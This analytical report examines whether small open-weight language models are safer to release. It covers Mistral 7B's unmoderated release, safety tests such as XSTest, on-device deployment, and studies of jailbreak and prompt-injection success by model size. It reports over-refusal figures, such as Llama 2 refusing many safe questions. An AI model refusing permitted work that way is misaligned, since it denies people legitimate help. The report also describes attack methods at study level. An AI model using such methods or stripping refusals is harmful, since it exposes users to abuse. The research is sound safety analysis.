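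Training after release is harder to allow for, since the developer can't know what others will do. If a company later specializes a small model in biology, a test of the unspecialized large model may no longer show the upper limit of the small model's abilities. Fine-tuning the large model before release, as OpenAI did, covers some of this risk. But METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out the case of a well-funded biology startup that retrains a model heavily and publishes the new weights for others to build on. Training methods also improve, which let DeepSeek make Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B much better at science months after the model's release.

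### Capability is only part of the risk

Even a sound ceiling on capability does not put a ceiling on total harm. A simple way to see this is to write the expected harm from a model as

harm = attempts × share that get past safeguards × average harm per success

A test for dangerous capabilities bears mainly on the last term. The number of attempts depends on who can get and run the model, and the share that succeed depends on its safeguards. Both can be higher for a smaller model. In OpenAI's tests, the 20B model gave unsafe replies involving minors about four times as often as the 120B model. OpenAI designed the test conversations to be difficult, so these rates don't predict the rates in ordinary use, but they show how a weaker model could do more harm in total.

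How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If no model in a family can help a novice make a biological weapon, the smallest one can't either, however many people use it, so testing the largest model is enough. But a model needs little skill to contribute to fraud, harassment, and abusive images or stories. Even the smallest GPT-2 could write convincing fake reviews. For harms like these, the whole family may be above any sensible threshold, and knowing that the small model is less capable than the large one does not help much.

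The difference in safeguards also matters less against a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Weaker refusals in a small model mostly help people who use it without modifying it.

### When the largest model fails

The largest model's result can be applied to the smaller ones only if the largest model falls below the threshold. If it reaches the threshold, the smaller models could fall on either side, so being less capable than the largest model does not show that they are safe.

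OpenAI was close to this position in 2025. In July it had treated ChatGPT agent, a closed system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. OpenAI could therefore no longer use that system's result to clear weaker models, and had to show separately that the 120B open model was below the threshold. If the 120B had failed too, the next step would have been to test the 20B. The 20B's low medical scores suggest that it might have passed in biology. But it is nearly as good as the 120B with software, so if the 120B had failed in hacking, the 20B might well have failed too.

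Developers will probably face this more often as their best models improve. Google's rule of thumb works only while some more capable model has passed its tests. Once the flagships fail, a developer has to test progressively less capable models until one passes, and the rule then covers only the models below that one. Wallace and colleagues warn that if AI keeps improving at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High.

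### What direct tests cost

Google defends its approach on grounds of efficiency, writing that it has to balance speed of development with targeted safety testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that, for a single model, the developer Reflection commissioned 1,500 hours of red-teaming by outside firms and an independent evaluation of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI recruited 12 scientists with doctorates just to set the human baseline for one of its biology tests. Repeating such work for every model size would take money and specialists away from testing the model most likely to be dangerous.

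The defense is much weaker for automated tests. Once a developer has written the questions and the grading program, running them on another model costs little, especially a small one. OpenAI ran the 20B model through more than a dozen general benchmarks, most of them at three reasoning settings. Its ProtocolQA test has 108 questions, so adding the 20B model's score would have been a minor expense, and OpenAI would have measured the model's biology ability instead of assuming it. Developers could run the automated tests on every size and save the human trials for the largest model and any smaller one that scores unexpectedly well.

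Amazon has tested a smaller model directly. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) covers its flagship. Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reported on a lower-tier model from the next generation. Amazon's threshold for weapons concerns interactive instruction that gives material help to a non-expert, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares it with other companies' thresholds. To check Nova 2.0 Lite against this threshold, Amazon used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, a set of chemical images, and independent uplift studies with human participants.

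The developer of Inkling-Small, an open-weight model, also tested the small version itself. Amazon's decision to do the same is more surprising, because Amazon keeps the Nova models on its own servers and could have restricted Nova 2.0 Lite later if it had misjudged the risk. Meta and OpenAI could not have restricted their small models after publishing them.

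## Mistral 7B and release without moderation

Meta, Google and OpenAI each ran at least some safety tests before publishing their small models. The French startup Mistral AI announced its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 without reporting any. Its release therefore looks like a good case for checking whether any developer treated small size as a substitute for testing.

### A link with no explanation

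Mistral was a few months old when it released Mistral 7B by posting a magnet link on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. Former employees of DeepMind and Meta had founded the company, and it had raised €105 million within four weeks of launching. A magnet link is a string of letters and numbers that lets people download a file from the computers of others who already have it. A file shared this way has no single host that could delete it, and it stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it.

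Mistral AI described its 7.3-billion-parameter model in *Mistral 7B*, a post dated September 27, 2023. Mistral reported that the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on every benchmark. The company published it under the Apache 2.0 license and told readers they could use it "without restrictions".

Mistral released a base model and a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, which it had fine-tuned on public datasets from Hugging Face. In its post, Mistral called the chat version a "quick demonstration" of how easily people could fine-tune the base model. It added that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

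404 Media compared archived copies of the page and found that Mistral had added that warning only after a researcher, Paul Röttger, began posting the model's answers on Twitter. Röttger's paper gives the same order of events. The earliest users therefore downloaded a chat model with no notice that it lacked safeguards.

In *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01*, a later listing on Microsoft's Azure service, Mistral AI described Mistral 7B as a pretrained base model that "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. This is a fair reason for a base model, but it does not explain why the chat version also lacked moderation. Mistral could have trained that version to refuse some requests during fine-tuning, as Meta had done with Llama 2's chat models.

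### What the testers found

Röttger, then at Bocconi University in Milan, published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media's reporters also tried the model. It gave advice on violence, self-harm and illegal drugs, and it argued for discrimination and persecution. It refused some requests but answered others that were nearly the same. 404 Media's headline mentioned murder and ethnic cleansing alongside the company's valuation, and its article interpreted the release as an ideological statement. Some coverage was friendlier. The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) presented the model as Europe's free contribution to generative AI.

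Röttger also objected to models that refuse too much. His earlier criticism of Llama 2 on that point had helped persuade Meta to drop the model's default safety instructions, and he was working on a test for the problem. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions. The researchers read every answer and classified it as a full answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal.

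| Model | Unsafe questions fully answered | Safe questions refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with guardrail prompt | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0% | 29.6% |
| Llama 2 70B chat with original safety prompt | 0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 8.4% |

Mistral's model was the most useful of these for innocent questions, but it was also by far the most likely to comply with harmful ones. Llama 2 had nearly the opposite fault of refusing too many innocent questions. GPT-4's results show that a model could handle both kinds fairly well, although OpenAI had far more resources than a startup with a three-month-old project.

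A second study, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, including Röttger, 2023), tested 15 models with 100 plainly dangerous prompts about suicide, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse. Three trained annotators labeled each response. Mistral 7B Instruct gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the prompts.

Both tests measure whether a model will answer, and neither shows that its answers would have helped anyone do harm. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate.

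### Mistral's guardrail prompt

Mistral responded with a system prompt, which is text that an application places before the user's message. Its four sentences instruct the model to be careful and respectful and to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. Röttger and colleagues write that Mistral created it shortly after they shared their results with the company.

*Mistral 7B*, the October paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests when given this prompt. Outside testers found that the prompt greatly reduced unsafe responses but did not eliminate them. On XSTest, the model still fully answered seven of the 200 unsafe questions. Vidgen and colleagues found that its unsafe responses fell to 10%.

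The difference may come from the choice of questions. *Safe Prompt*, a later Mistral AI documentation page, credits the adversarial prompts the company used to "the community". If Mistral wrote its four sentences with those prompts at hand, a perfect score on them would be weak evidence about performance on new ones.

Mistral's safety prompt slightly lowered the quality of the model's answers. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, the model's score fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With Llama 2's safety prompt instead, it fell to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also showed that Mistral's model, with its own prompt, would explain how to kill a Linux process, while Llama 2 13B, with Meta's prompt, refused. But Mistral's prompt also caused some needless refusals on XSTest. It worked unevenly too, as the model refused to justify discrimination against some groups but still justified it against others.

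A safety prompt placed before the user's message helps a company running a customer-service chatbot, because the company controls that text. But a person who runs the model at home and wants a harmful answer can leave the prompt out.

### Who should add the safeguards

Röttger mainly objected to Mistral's lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned" in Mistral's public statements, and that the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them. He said Mistral should have been explicit from the start if it meant to share an unmoderated model. He thought a well-funded company had a duty to be open about this, especially when presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which had safety as a design principle.

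Mistral did not immediately reply to 404 Media, but Arthur Mensch, one of its founders, answered the criticism at a conference on October 4. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Mensch compared a model to a programming language, which can be used to write ordinary software or malware. He thought the best route to safety was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it in what it may answer. He held application makers responsible for safe distribution, and thought companies like Mistral should supply the tools for adding guardrails.

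Mistral AI had already made a broader case for open models on the day of the announcement, in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). The company argued that open models let application developers set their own guardrails and editorial tone instead of accepting a provider's. It called community development the surest way to fight censorship and bias. It also claimed a safety benefit, because public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws and use them to detect misinformation.

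Mensch's comparison works well for the base model, which is hard to use for much without further work, but less well for the chat version. Someone who downloads the chat version can talk to it directly, so there may be no application maker to take the responsibility Mensch assigned. A teenager in distress who used it on a home computer would have been protected only by whatever safeguards Mistral had included.

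Withholding the chat version of Mistral 7B would have done little to stop determined people. Mistral made it with public data and, by its own account, "no tricks", so others could have made something similar from the base model within days. But safeguards in the chat version would still have protected people who used it unmodified.

Defenders of open models also argued that the information was already online. 404 Media granted this, but pointed out that a Google search for how to kill a spouse shows a domestic violence hotline first. The argument is also weaker when someone asks a model to write something, because a web page about phishing doesn't contain a message written for a particular victim. In the test by Vidgen and colleagues, Mistral did worst on scams and fraud, where 65% of its responses were unsafe, and some of those prompts asked for a finished text such as a phishing email.

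Mistral partly addressed Röttger's complaint by adding the warning. The 175 prompts in its paper also served as a partial safety evaluation, but they tested only whether the model would refuse, not what someone could do with it when it complied.

### The part size played

In its announcement, its paper and Mensch's reported remarks, Mistral presented the model's size as an achievement and as a matter of speed and cost. It did not defend the release by arguing that a model with 7 billion parameters could do little harm.

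Mistral argued that a model's size had become a poor guide to its ability. Its launch essay listed the smallest models to score above 60% on the MMLU exam. In two years the record had fallen from 280 billion parameters to 70 billion, then 34 billion, then 7 billion with Mistral's own model. Having made this argument, the company could not easily reassure critics by saying the model was small. Röttger called Mistral 7B "a big model that is likely to be widely-used".

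Mistral's later conduct is better evidence than its silence about whether it omitted safeguards from Mistral 7B because the model was small. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* uses the same words about a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanisms, although Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Mistral 7B. If small size had been the reason, Mistral should have added safeguards to the larger model.

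Mistral AI's licenses also indicate that it did not choose which models to restrict by assuming that larger ones were more dangerous. *Model weights*, a documentation page from 2025, lists the 140.6-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0 and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 8B under a more restrictive research license. The page invites anyone who wants a commercial license to contact Mistral's sales team.

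Size also did little to explain which models refused. Vidgen and colleagues tested several open models with similar parameter counts, and their results without a safety prompt varied enormously:

| Model | Parameters | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-α | 7B | 9% |
| Zephyr-β | 7B | 36% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7B | 49% |
| Llama 2 chat | 13B | 0% |
| Vicuna | 13B | 24% |
| Wizard-Mega | 13B | 50% |
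| Dolly v2 | 12B | 69% |
| Falcon | 40B | 1% |

Both Zephyr models are versions of Mistral 7B that others had fine-tuned. The three models at the top of the table therefore share a base and a size, but differ in their later training. Despite the outcry, Mistral's model was far from the worst in the test, and many of the open models tested had no safeguards at all.

The dispute was about openness and responsibility, and the same people could have had it about a model of almost any size. So it is a poor example of the presumption that small models are safe to release openly, though an outsider who saw only a small model published without tests might easily take it for one.

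### From separate filters to built-in refusals

For the next two years Mistral mostly followed the division of labor that Mensch had described. In November 2024 it released a moderation service, also used in its own chatbot, that sorts text into nine categories of harm (Mistral AI, *Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). In 2025 Mistral still stated on its *Model weights* page that its open models "are not tuned for safety", because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The models on that page ranged from 3 billion to 140.6 billion parameters.

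The tools have improved since then. Mistral has retired the four-sentence prompt as an option in its paid service and now recommends custom guardrails, which let customers choose the categories and thresholds. A new version of its moderation model, released in March 2026, also detects jailbreaks. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open safety filter with 3 billion parameters that the company published in August. The deployer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the filter returns a score. It runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so someone running a small model at home could use it too.

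Mistral changed its practice more noticeably with its largest model, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. It opened a hosted preview on October 6, 2026, but held back the weights. In the meantime, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. Mistral published the weights on October 29 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

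This time Mistral advertised refusals. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* says the model has built-in guardrails and an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious hacking requests, compared with 51% to 94% for the other open models Mistral tested. The company still objects to safeguards that a provider controls. It argues that closed models hamper defenders by refusing legitimate security work, and it markets Large 4 partly as a model that will do that work.

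Mistral published its first small model with no reported tests and its largest only after outside red-teaming. This difference could reflect a presumption that small models are safe, but the releases were three years apart, and Mistral discusses the testing in connection with hacking ability, not parameter count. Mistral also kept training the largest model for three weeks after the preview, and its score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 28% to 41%. Any red-teaming done on the early version would therefore have understated what the published weights could do.

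## Running on phones and laptops as a reason for open release

Developers have justified releasing small models openly more by where the models can run than by how little harm they can do. A model on a phone can work without a network connection, and its user doesn't have to send private messages to a company's server. This argument is about benefits, so it doesn't depend on presuming that small models are safe, and a developer could think a small model somewhat dangerous and still publish it because it is useful on a phone. The argument's weakness is that a model can run on a phone without its developer publishing the weights.

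### The case for local use

When Meta launched the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it said that running them locally can make answers feel instantaneous, because nothing has to travel to a server, and can keep messages and calendar entries on the phone. Meta's example was an app that summarizes the last ten messages a person received, picks out the tasks and sends calendar invitations for follow-up meetings. Five months earlier, Microsoft had presented the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini as a model that could run on a phone.

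Google has since made the same case. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) calls the model "Privacy-First & Offline Ready". For Gemma 4, released in April 2026, Google added that local use is cost-effective for app developers. PrismML, a startup that compresses models, explains why in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and a cloud provider charges for the tokens in every call. On the user's own device, PrismML argues, the marginal cost is zero, though running the model still drains the battery.

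Running a model locally makes privacy possible but doesn't guarantee it. Meta points out that the app controls which requests stay on the phone and which go to a larger model in the cloud, so the user still has to trust the app.

The argument is most persuasive where internet connections are poor. *Маленькие ИИ-модели постепенно покоряют мир* (Antipov, 2026) describes RxScanner, a handheld device for detecting fake medicines that pharmacies in more than ten countries were using by 2019. It shines infrared light through a pill, and an AI model identifies the drug from its chemical profile. That year, the entrepreneur Adebayo Alonge was preparing to demonstrate it in Cape Town, but the model ran on a server 14,000 kilometers away and each test took more than five minutes. His engineers shrank the model and moved it to an Android phone in two hours. A later version of RxScanner took the same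 approach, though it still has to connect occasionally to receive the profiles of new drugs. Mozilla gives a similar example from East Africa, where farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

RxScanner's model recognizes medicines, but a language model would benefit as much from working offline. The engineers who moved RxScanner's model to run locally already had it, so they got the full benefit of local use without publishing anything.

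### What a phone can run

To write each token, a phone has to read roughly the whole model out of its memory. This puts a simple limit on speed:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the model

Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read in a second. Meta measured the Llama 3.2 models on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone, and the results follow this rule closely. The last column shows file size multiplied by speed.

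| Version | File size | Tokens per second | Data read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 16 bits | 2,358 MB | 19.2 | 45 GB |
| 1B, quantized | 1,083 MB | 50.2 | 54 GB |
| 3B, 16 bits | 6,129 MB | 7.6 | 47 GB |
| 3B, quantized | 2,435 MB | 19.7 | 48 GB |

The file sizes vary almost sixfold, but the phone reads between 45 and 54 gigabytes per second in every case. Quantization therefore seems to speed up these models mainly by reducing the amount of data the phone has to read. It also shortened the wait for the first token, from 1.0 second to 0.3 seconds for the 1B model and from 3.0 seconds to 0.7 seconds for the 3B model.

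Quantization also reduced what the models could do. The quantized versions accept about 8,000 tokens of text at once instead of 128,000, and the fastest 1B version scored more than a third lower than the original on a test of using software tools. Meta avoided most of that loss in a second quantized version, which it trained further at the lower precision. That version scored 23.7 on the tool test, compared with 25.7 for the original, and still produced 45.8 tokens a second.

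By 2026, phones could run considerably more capable models. E2B and E4B are the two smallest Gemma 4 models.

| Model | File size | Phone | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.6 GB | Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | 52 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.6 GB | iPhone 17 Pro | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.7 GB | Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | 22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.7 GB | iPhone 17 Pro | 25 |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 3.9 GB | iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11 |

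The Gemma speeds are Google's own figures, measured on the phones' graphics processors. On a MacBook Pro laptop with an M4 Max chip, E4B reaches 101 tokens a second. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) reports that E2B can run in less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory on some devices and generates 7.6 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

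Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. PrismML compressed it into Bonsai 27B by reducing each parameter to plus or minus one, with a scaling factor for each group of parameters. An iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory lets an app use only about 6, so fitting a model on a phone is harder than the advertised memory suggests.

The model's average over 15 benchmarks fell from 85.0 to 76.1. In PrismML's own table, the phone version's tool-use score fell from 80.0 to 66.0, although the company writes that tool use stays within a few points of the original. That is a large drop for a model it recommends for agents. Battery life is also a limit. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model that fits on an iPhone* reports about 672 tokens per percentage point of charge, with the chip slowing slightly after five minutes. At that rate, an answer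 that took 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 15% of the battery, and it would take about 15 minutes.

Parameter count is becoming a poor guide even to which models fit on a phone. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* counts a model as small if it fits in 8 gigabytes of memory after quantization, however many parameters it has.

All the phones in the 2026 table are expensive. Someone who used Gemma 4 for three weeks on a mid-range Samsung Galaxy A35 reports on DEV Community that E4B produced about 3.5 tokens a second and E2B 5 to 7. At 3.5 tokens a second, a 300-word answer takes about two minutes. This is one person's test, but people with poor connections are probably more likely to own a phone like this than a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Antipov cites the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that only slightly more than a third of the phones shipped in 2025 could run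 generative AI at all.

### Closed models on the same phones

Google and Apple already provide most of these benefits without requiring anyone to download open weights. Google says its Gemini Nano model was available on over 140 million Android devices by April 2026. The model can describe images offline for blind people, and Google also promotes it for detecting scams during phone calls. In August, *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced phones that run the latest version. Apps send requests to the model through AICore, a service built into Android, so their developers never have to handle the weights.

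Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. Apple keeps the larger model in the phone's flash storage, which has more space than working memory but is slower, and loads between 1 and 4 billion parameters into working memory depending on the request. Apple did not offer the weights for download. App developers can build on its on-device model through a programming interface, as Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* explains.

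Privacy, offline use, short delays and low running costs are good reasons to put a model on a device, but much weaker reasons to publish its weights. Google, for example, does both with nearly the same models. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that one version of Gemini Nano 4 comes from Gemma 4 E2B and the other from E4B, both of which Google has published. On phones that support Gemini Nano 4, people could have much the same model locally even if Google had never released Gemma.

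Distributing a closed model on phones carries some of the risk of publishing it, because the weights are on the user's hardware and a skilled person might find a way to copy them. A company that thought a model too dangerous to publish should also hesitate to put it on 140 million devices.

### What published weights add

Published weights let other people adapt a model, sometimes in ways its developer did not plan. For example, Alibaba published a model too large for most laptops, and another company turned it into Bonsai 27B, which fits on a phone. This is the best reply to the comparison with closed models, because publication can bring local use to devices and purposes the original developer has not served. Adaptation by others also means that a developer can't assume a model will stay off phones just because its files are too big at release.

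Marcelo José Rovai, a professor at the Federal University of Itajubá in Brazil, uses small models for specialized work. Antipov describes an experiment in which Rovai ran a language model on a $50 Arduino board and used it with sensor data to look for small pools where mosquitoes might breed. The whole system drew about three watts. Rovai cites Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 as useful models because their open weights let people fine-tune them on data from a particular field.

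Open weights also make a model easier to audit. A researcher can study its internal workings, test it as often as needed and keep the exact version tested. Someone who can only send requests to a closed on-device model can't study its internal workings, and the vendor may replace the model in an update. However, open weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, so an auditor may not be able to trace why it behaves as it does. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires of open-source AI.

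The last benefit is independence from vendors. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues that people should be able to own AI systems instead of renting them. Krikorian's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The vendor of a closed phone model decides which languages and devices to support and when to end that support. For instance, Google's preview of Gemini Nano 4 requires a phone with AICore, but *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* directs people with other phones to a separate app that runs the open Gemma models.

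How much independence users get depends on the license. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard license with few conditions. Meta's license for Llama 3.2 lets the company end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms.

Small models bring these benefits to the most people because so many devices can run them. Small size can therefore be a reason to release a model openly, even if it doesn't lower the risk.

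### What the developer gives up

Local use and publication remove different controls, as a comparison of the three arrangements shows.

| Control | Hosted model | Closed model on a phone | Open model on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | The developer runs them on its servers | The developer can build them into the phone's software | The user or app maker decides whether to run them |
| Logs | The developer can record every request | Requests can stay on the phone | Requests can stay on the phone |
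| Bans | The developer can close an account | The developer may be able to block an app | The developer has nothing to block |
| Correction | A fix reaches everyone at once | A fix can arrive with a software update | Old copies keep working |

When a model moves onto a phone, the developer mainly loses its logs, and with them most of its ability to notice and ban an abusive user. Users can't get the privacy benefit without this loss.

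A developer that keeps its on-device model closed can still control the model's filters and updates, and would lose both controls by publishing the weights. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages, and according to AgentWiki, AICore updates Gemini Nano automatically.

Under the Llama 3.2 license, Meta can end the rights of someone who violates the terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta first has to learn of the violation, and it provides an email address for reports.

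Meta warns that smaller models bring "a different alignment profile" and recommends "lighter system safeguards" on phones, such as Llama Guard 3-1B, a model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content.

Meta made its safeguards lighter because space on a phone is limited, and it does not argue that small models need less protection. According to Meta, the filter originally took up 2,858 megabytes, more than two and a half times as much as the quantized 1B model it might be guarding. Meta cut it to 438 megabytes. The smaller filter still adds 40% to the storage the model needs, and running a second model takes time and battery power. App makers therefore have a practical reason to leave it out.

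Meta expects developers to add these safeguards. As with Mistral 7B, someone who loads Llama 3.2 into a general-purpose chat app gets only the filter that the app's maker included, if any.

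## How small size can make misuse easier

Small models are cheap, private and easy to build into other software, which helps dishonest users as much as honest ones. The presumption's last premise, that size affects risk only through capability, does not account for these advantages.

### What a small model makes cheaper

The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in 2025 differ in the hardware they need. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) lists the 20B version as a file of about 14 gigabytes and the 120B as one of about 65. The 20B fits on a good gaming card. To run the 120B on graphics processors, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues used a server with two professional cards of 45 gigabytes each. Tse and colleagues write that a model that costs little to run takes correspondingly less effort to misuse. Anyone can rent a server big enough for the 120B, but that costs money and requires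 an account with a company.

The computing needed to fine-tune a model grows roughly in proportion to its size. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes about 330 times as much computing as fine-tuning the 1.23-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the same examples. Someone who wants to remove a small model's refusals, or specialize it in fraud, can therefore keep trying after many failed attempts, though researchers who want to make the model safer save just as much computing.

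Small models also make it cheap to generate text in bulk. At the 101 tokens a second that Gemma 4 E4B reaches on a MacBook Pro, a laptop running all day would produce about 20,000 messages of 300 words each, for the price of the electricity. Raz and colleagues estimate that one complete run of their experimental ransomware uses 23,000 tokens, costing about $0.70 on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5. They say a smaller open model could reduce that cost to zero, though someone would still have to pay for the computer and the power.

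The cost of each attempt matters because an attempt is worth making whenever

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

A scam that earns $700 per victim breaks even with one success in 1,000 attempts if each attempt costs 70 cents, and with one in 100,000 if each costs 0.7 cents. If the attacker's other costs are low too, a cheap model can be worth using even though it fails far more often than an expensive one.

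Running a model at home also leaves no record with a provider. The same is true of a large open model on private hardware, but few people own hardware that can run one. Raz and colleagues chose open models for their experiment partly because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and suspend the accounts that make them. A hosted service can also put hidden marks in its output, which the user of a local model can leave out. Tse and colleagues warn that leaving them out makes it harder for websites to recognize synthetic text and images.

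Finally, a small model can be hidden inside another program. The quantized Llama 3.2 1B works offline and takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, no more than many ordinary apps. A 65-gigabyte file would be much harder to hide. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a much smaller model with 28 million parameters, which would need only 56 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But it only writes the opening words of an answer for a large cloud model to continue, so it would be little use to a criminal by itself.

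### Do small models refuse less often?

If small models also had weaker safeguards, people could misuse them without modifying them. One comparison seems to show a large difference between smaller and larger models. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's rules. Another language model judged the answers, and people checked some of its verdicts. In all four model families tested at two sizes, the injections worked on the smaller model between 31% and 71% of the time and never worked on the larger one.

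The zeros are suspicious, however. Mistral 7B also scored zero, although Mistral had said the model's chat version had no moderation mechanism. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the blank replies to internal safety blocking and count them as safe, but a technical fault seems at least as likely. In their second test, which used 73 jailbreaks, Qwen3 4B gave no answer they could classify.

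In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, 59 in all, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, from asking directly to elaborate automated jailbreaks. They included the same Llama and Qwen models, so the results are easy to compare. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

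| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues, prompt injections | 30.9 | 0 | 71.3 | 0 |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, jailbreaks | 9.6 | 49.3 | 11.0 | No usable answers |
| Wang and colleagues, direct requests | 21.4 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, average of 12 methods | 29.1 | 39.3 | 50.4 | 40.5 |

The 3B Llama did better than the 1B on the prompt injections and worse on everything else. Part of the 1B's advantage on the jailbreaks may be accidental, because the 1B timed out on 31 of the 73 jailbreaks and the 3B on 20.

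Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between size and average vulnerability across all 59 models (+0.11), but none had more than 5 billion parameters, so this result can't show how small models compare with large ones. As a baseline, the researchers added two larger models, with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters, which answered about a fifth of direct harmful requests. Two related models of the 12-billion-parameter one, each with 1.6 billion parameters, answered 61% and 76%. The larger models' advantage mostly disappeared under more sophisticated attacks, and Qwen3 14B's average vulnerability across the 12 attack methods was almost the same as Qwen3 4B's.

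Models with higher MMLU scores complied less often with direct requests but more often with attacks spread over several turns, probably because an elaborate jailbreak works only if the model can follow it. The weakest models lost track of the conversation and wrote something irrelevant, which counts as resisting the attack.

Studies of larger models don't find that size brings safety either. *HarmBench* (2024) reports no correlation between size and resistance to attack within six model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, though it notes that earlier work had suggested larger models were harder to break. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and scored each by its worst results under several kinds of attack. Larger models were more vulnerable in most families, though not in Google's Gemma. *A Comprehensive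 Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports the same trend for one type of attack, which succeeded 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

Li and colleagues rank gpt-oss-20b first, ahead of gpt-oss-120b, whereas OpenAI's own tests found the 20B model slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Such reversals are common. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the effect of size depends on the risk and often on the method of testing. It adds that most studies compare only two to five sizes, or models from unrelated families.

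A low parameter count is a poor predictor of weak refusals. There is some support for the narrower claim that many very small models comply too readily with plain harmful requests. More than a third of the 59 models answered over half of these requests. This matters because unskilled users are the least likely to try anything more elaborate.

### Is there room for both skill and refusal?

Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that small models have weak safeguards because general ability and habits of refusal compete for the same limited space in, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters.

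The best evidence for this comes from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which scored 121 models on a combination of safety, security and privacy tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rose from 59.0 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gained only about 3 more by 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues infer that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behavior, and that training matters more above that size. However, the combined score also counts factual accuracy and secure programming, which improve with general ability, so some of the rise may be unrelated to refusals.

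*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning. This fits the idea that safety and reasoning compete, but it doesn't establish that small models lose more reasoning ability than large ones.

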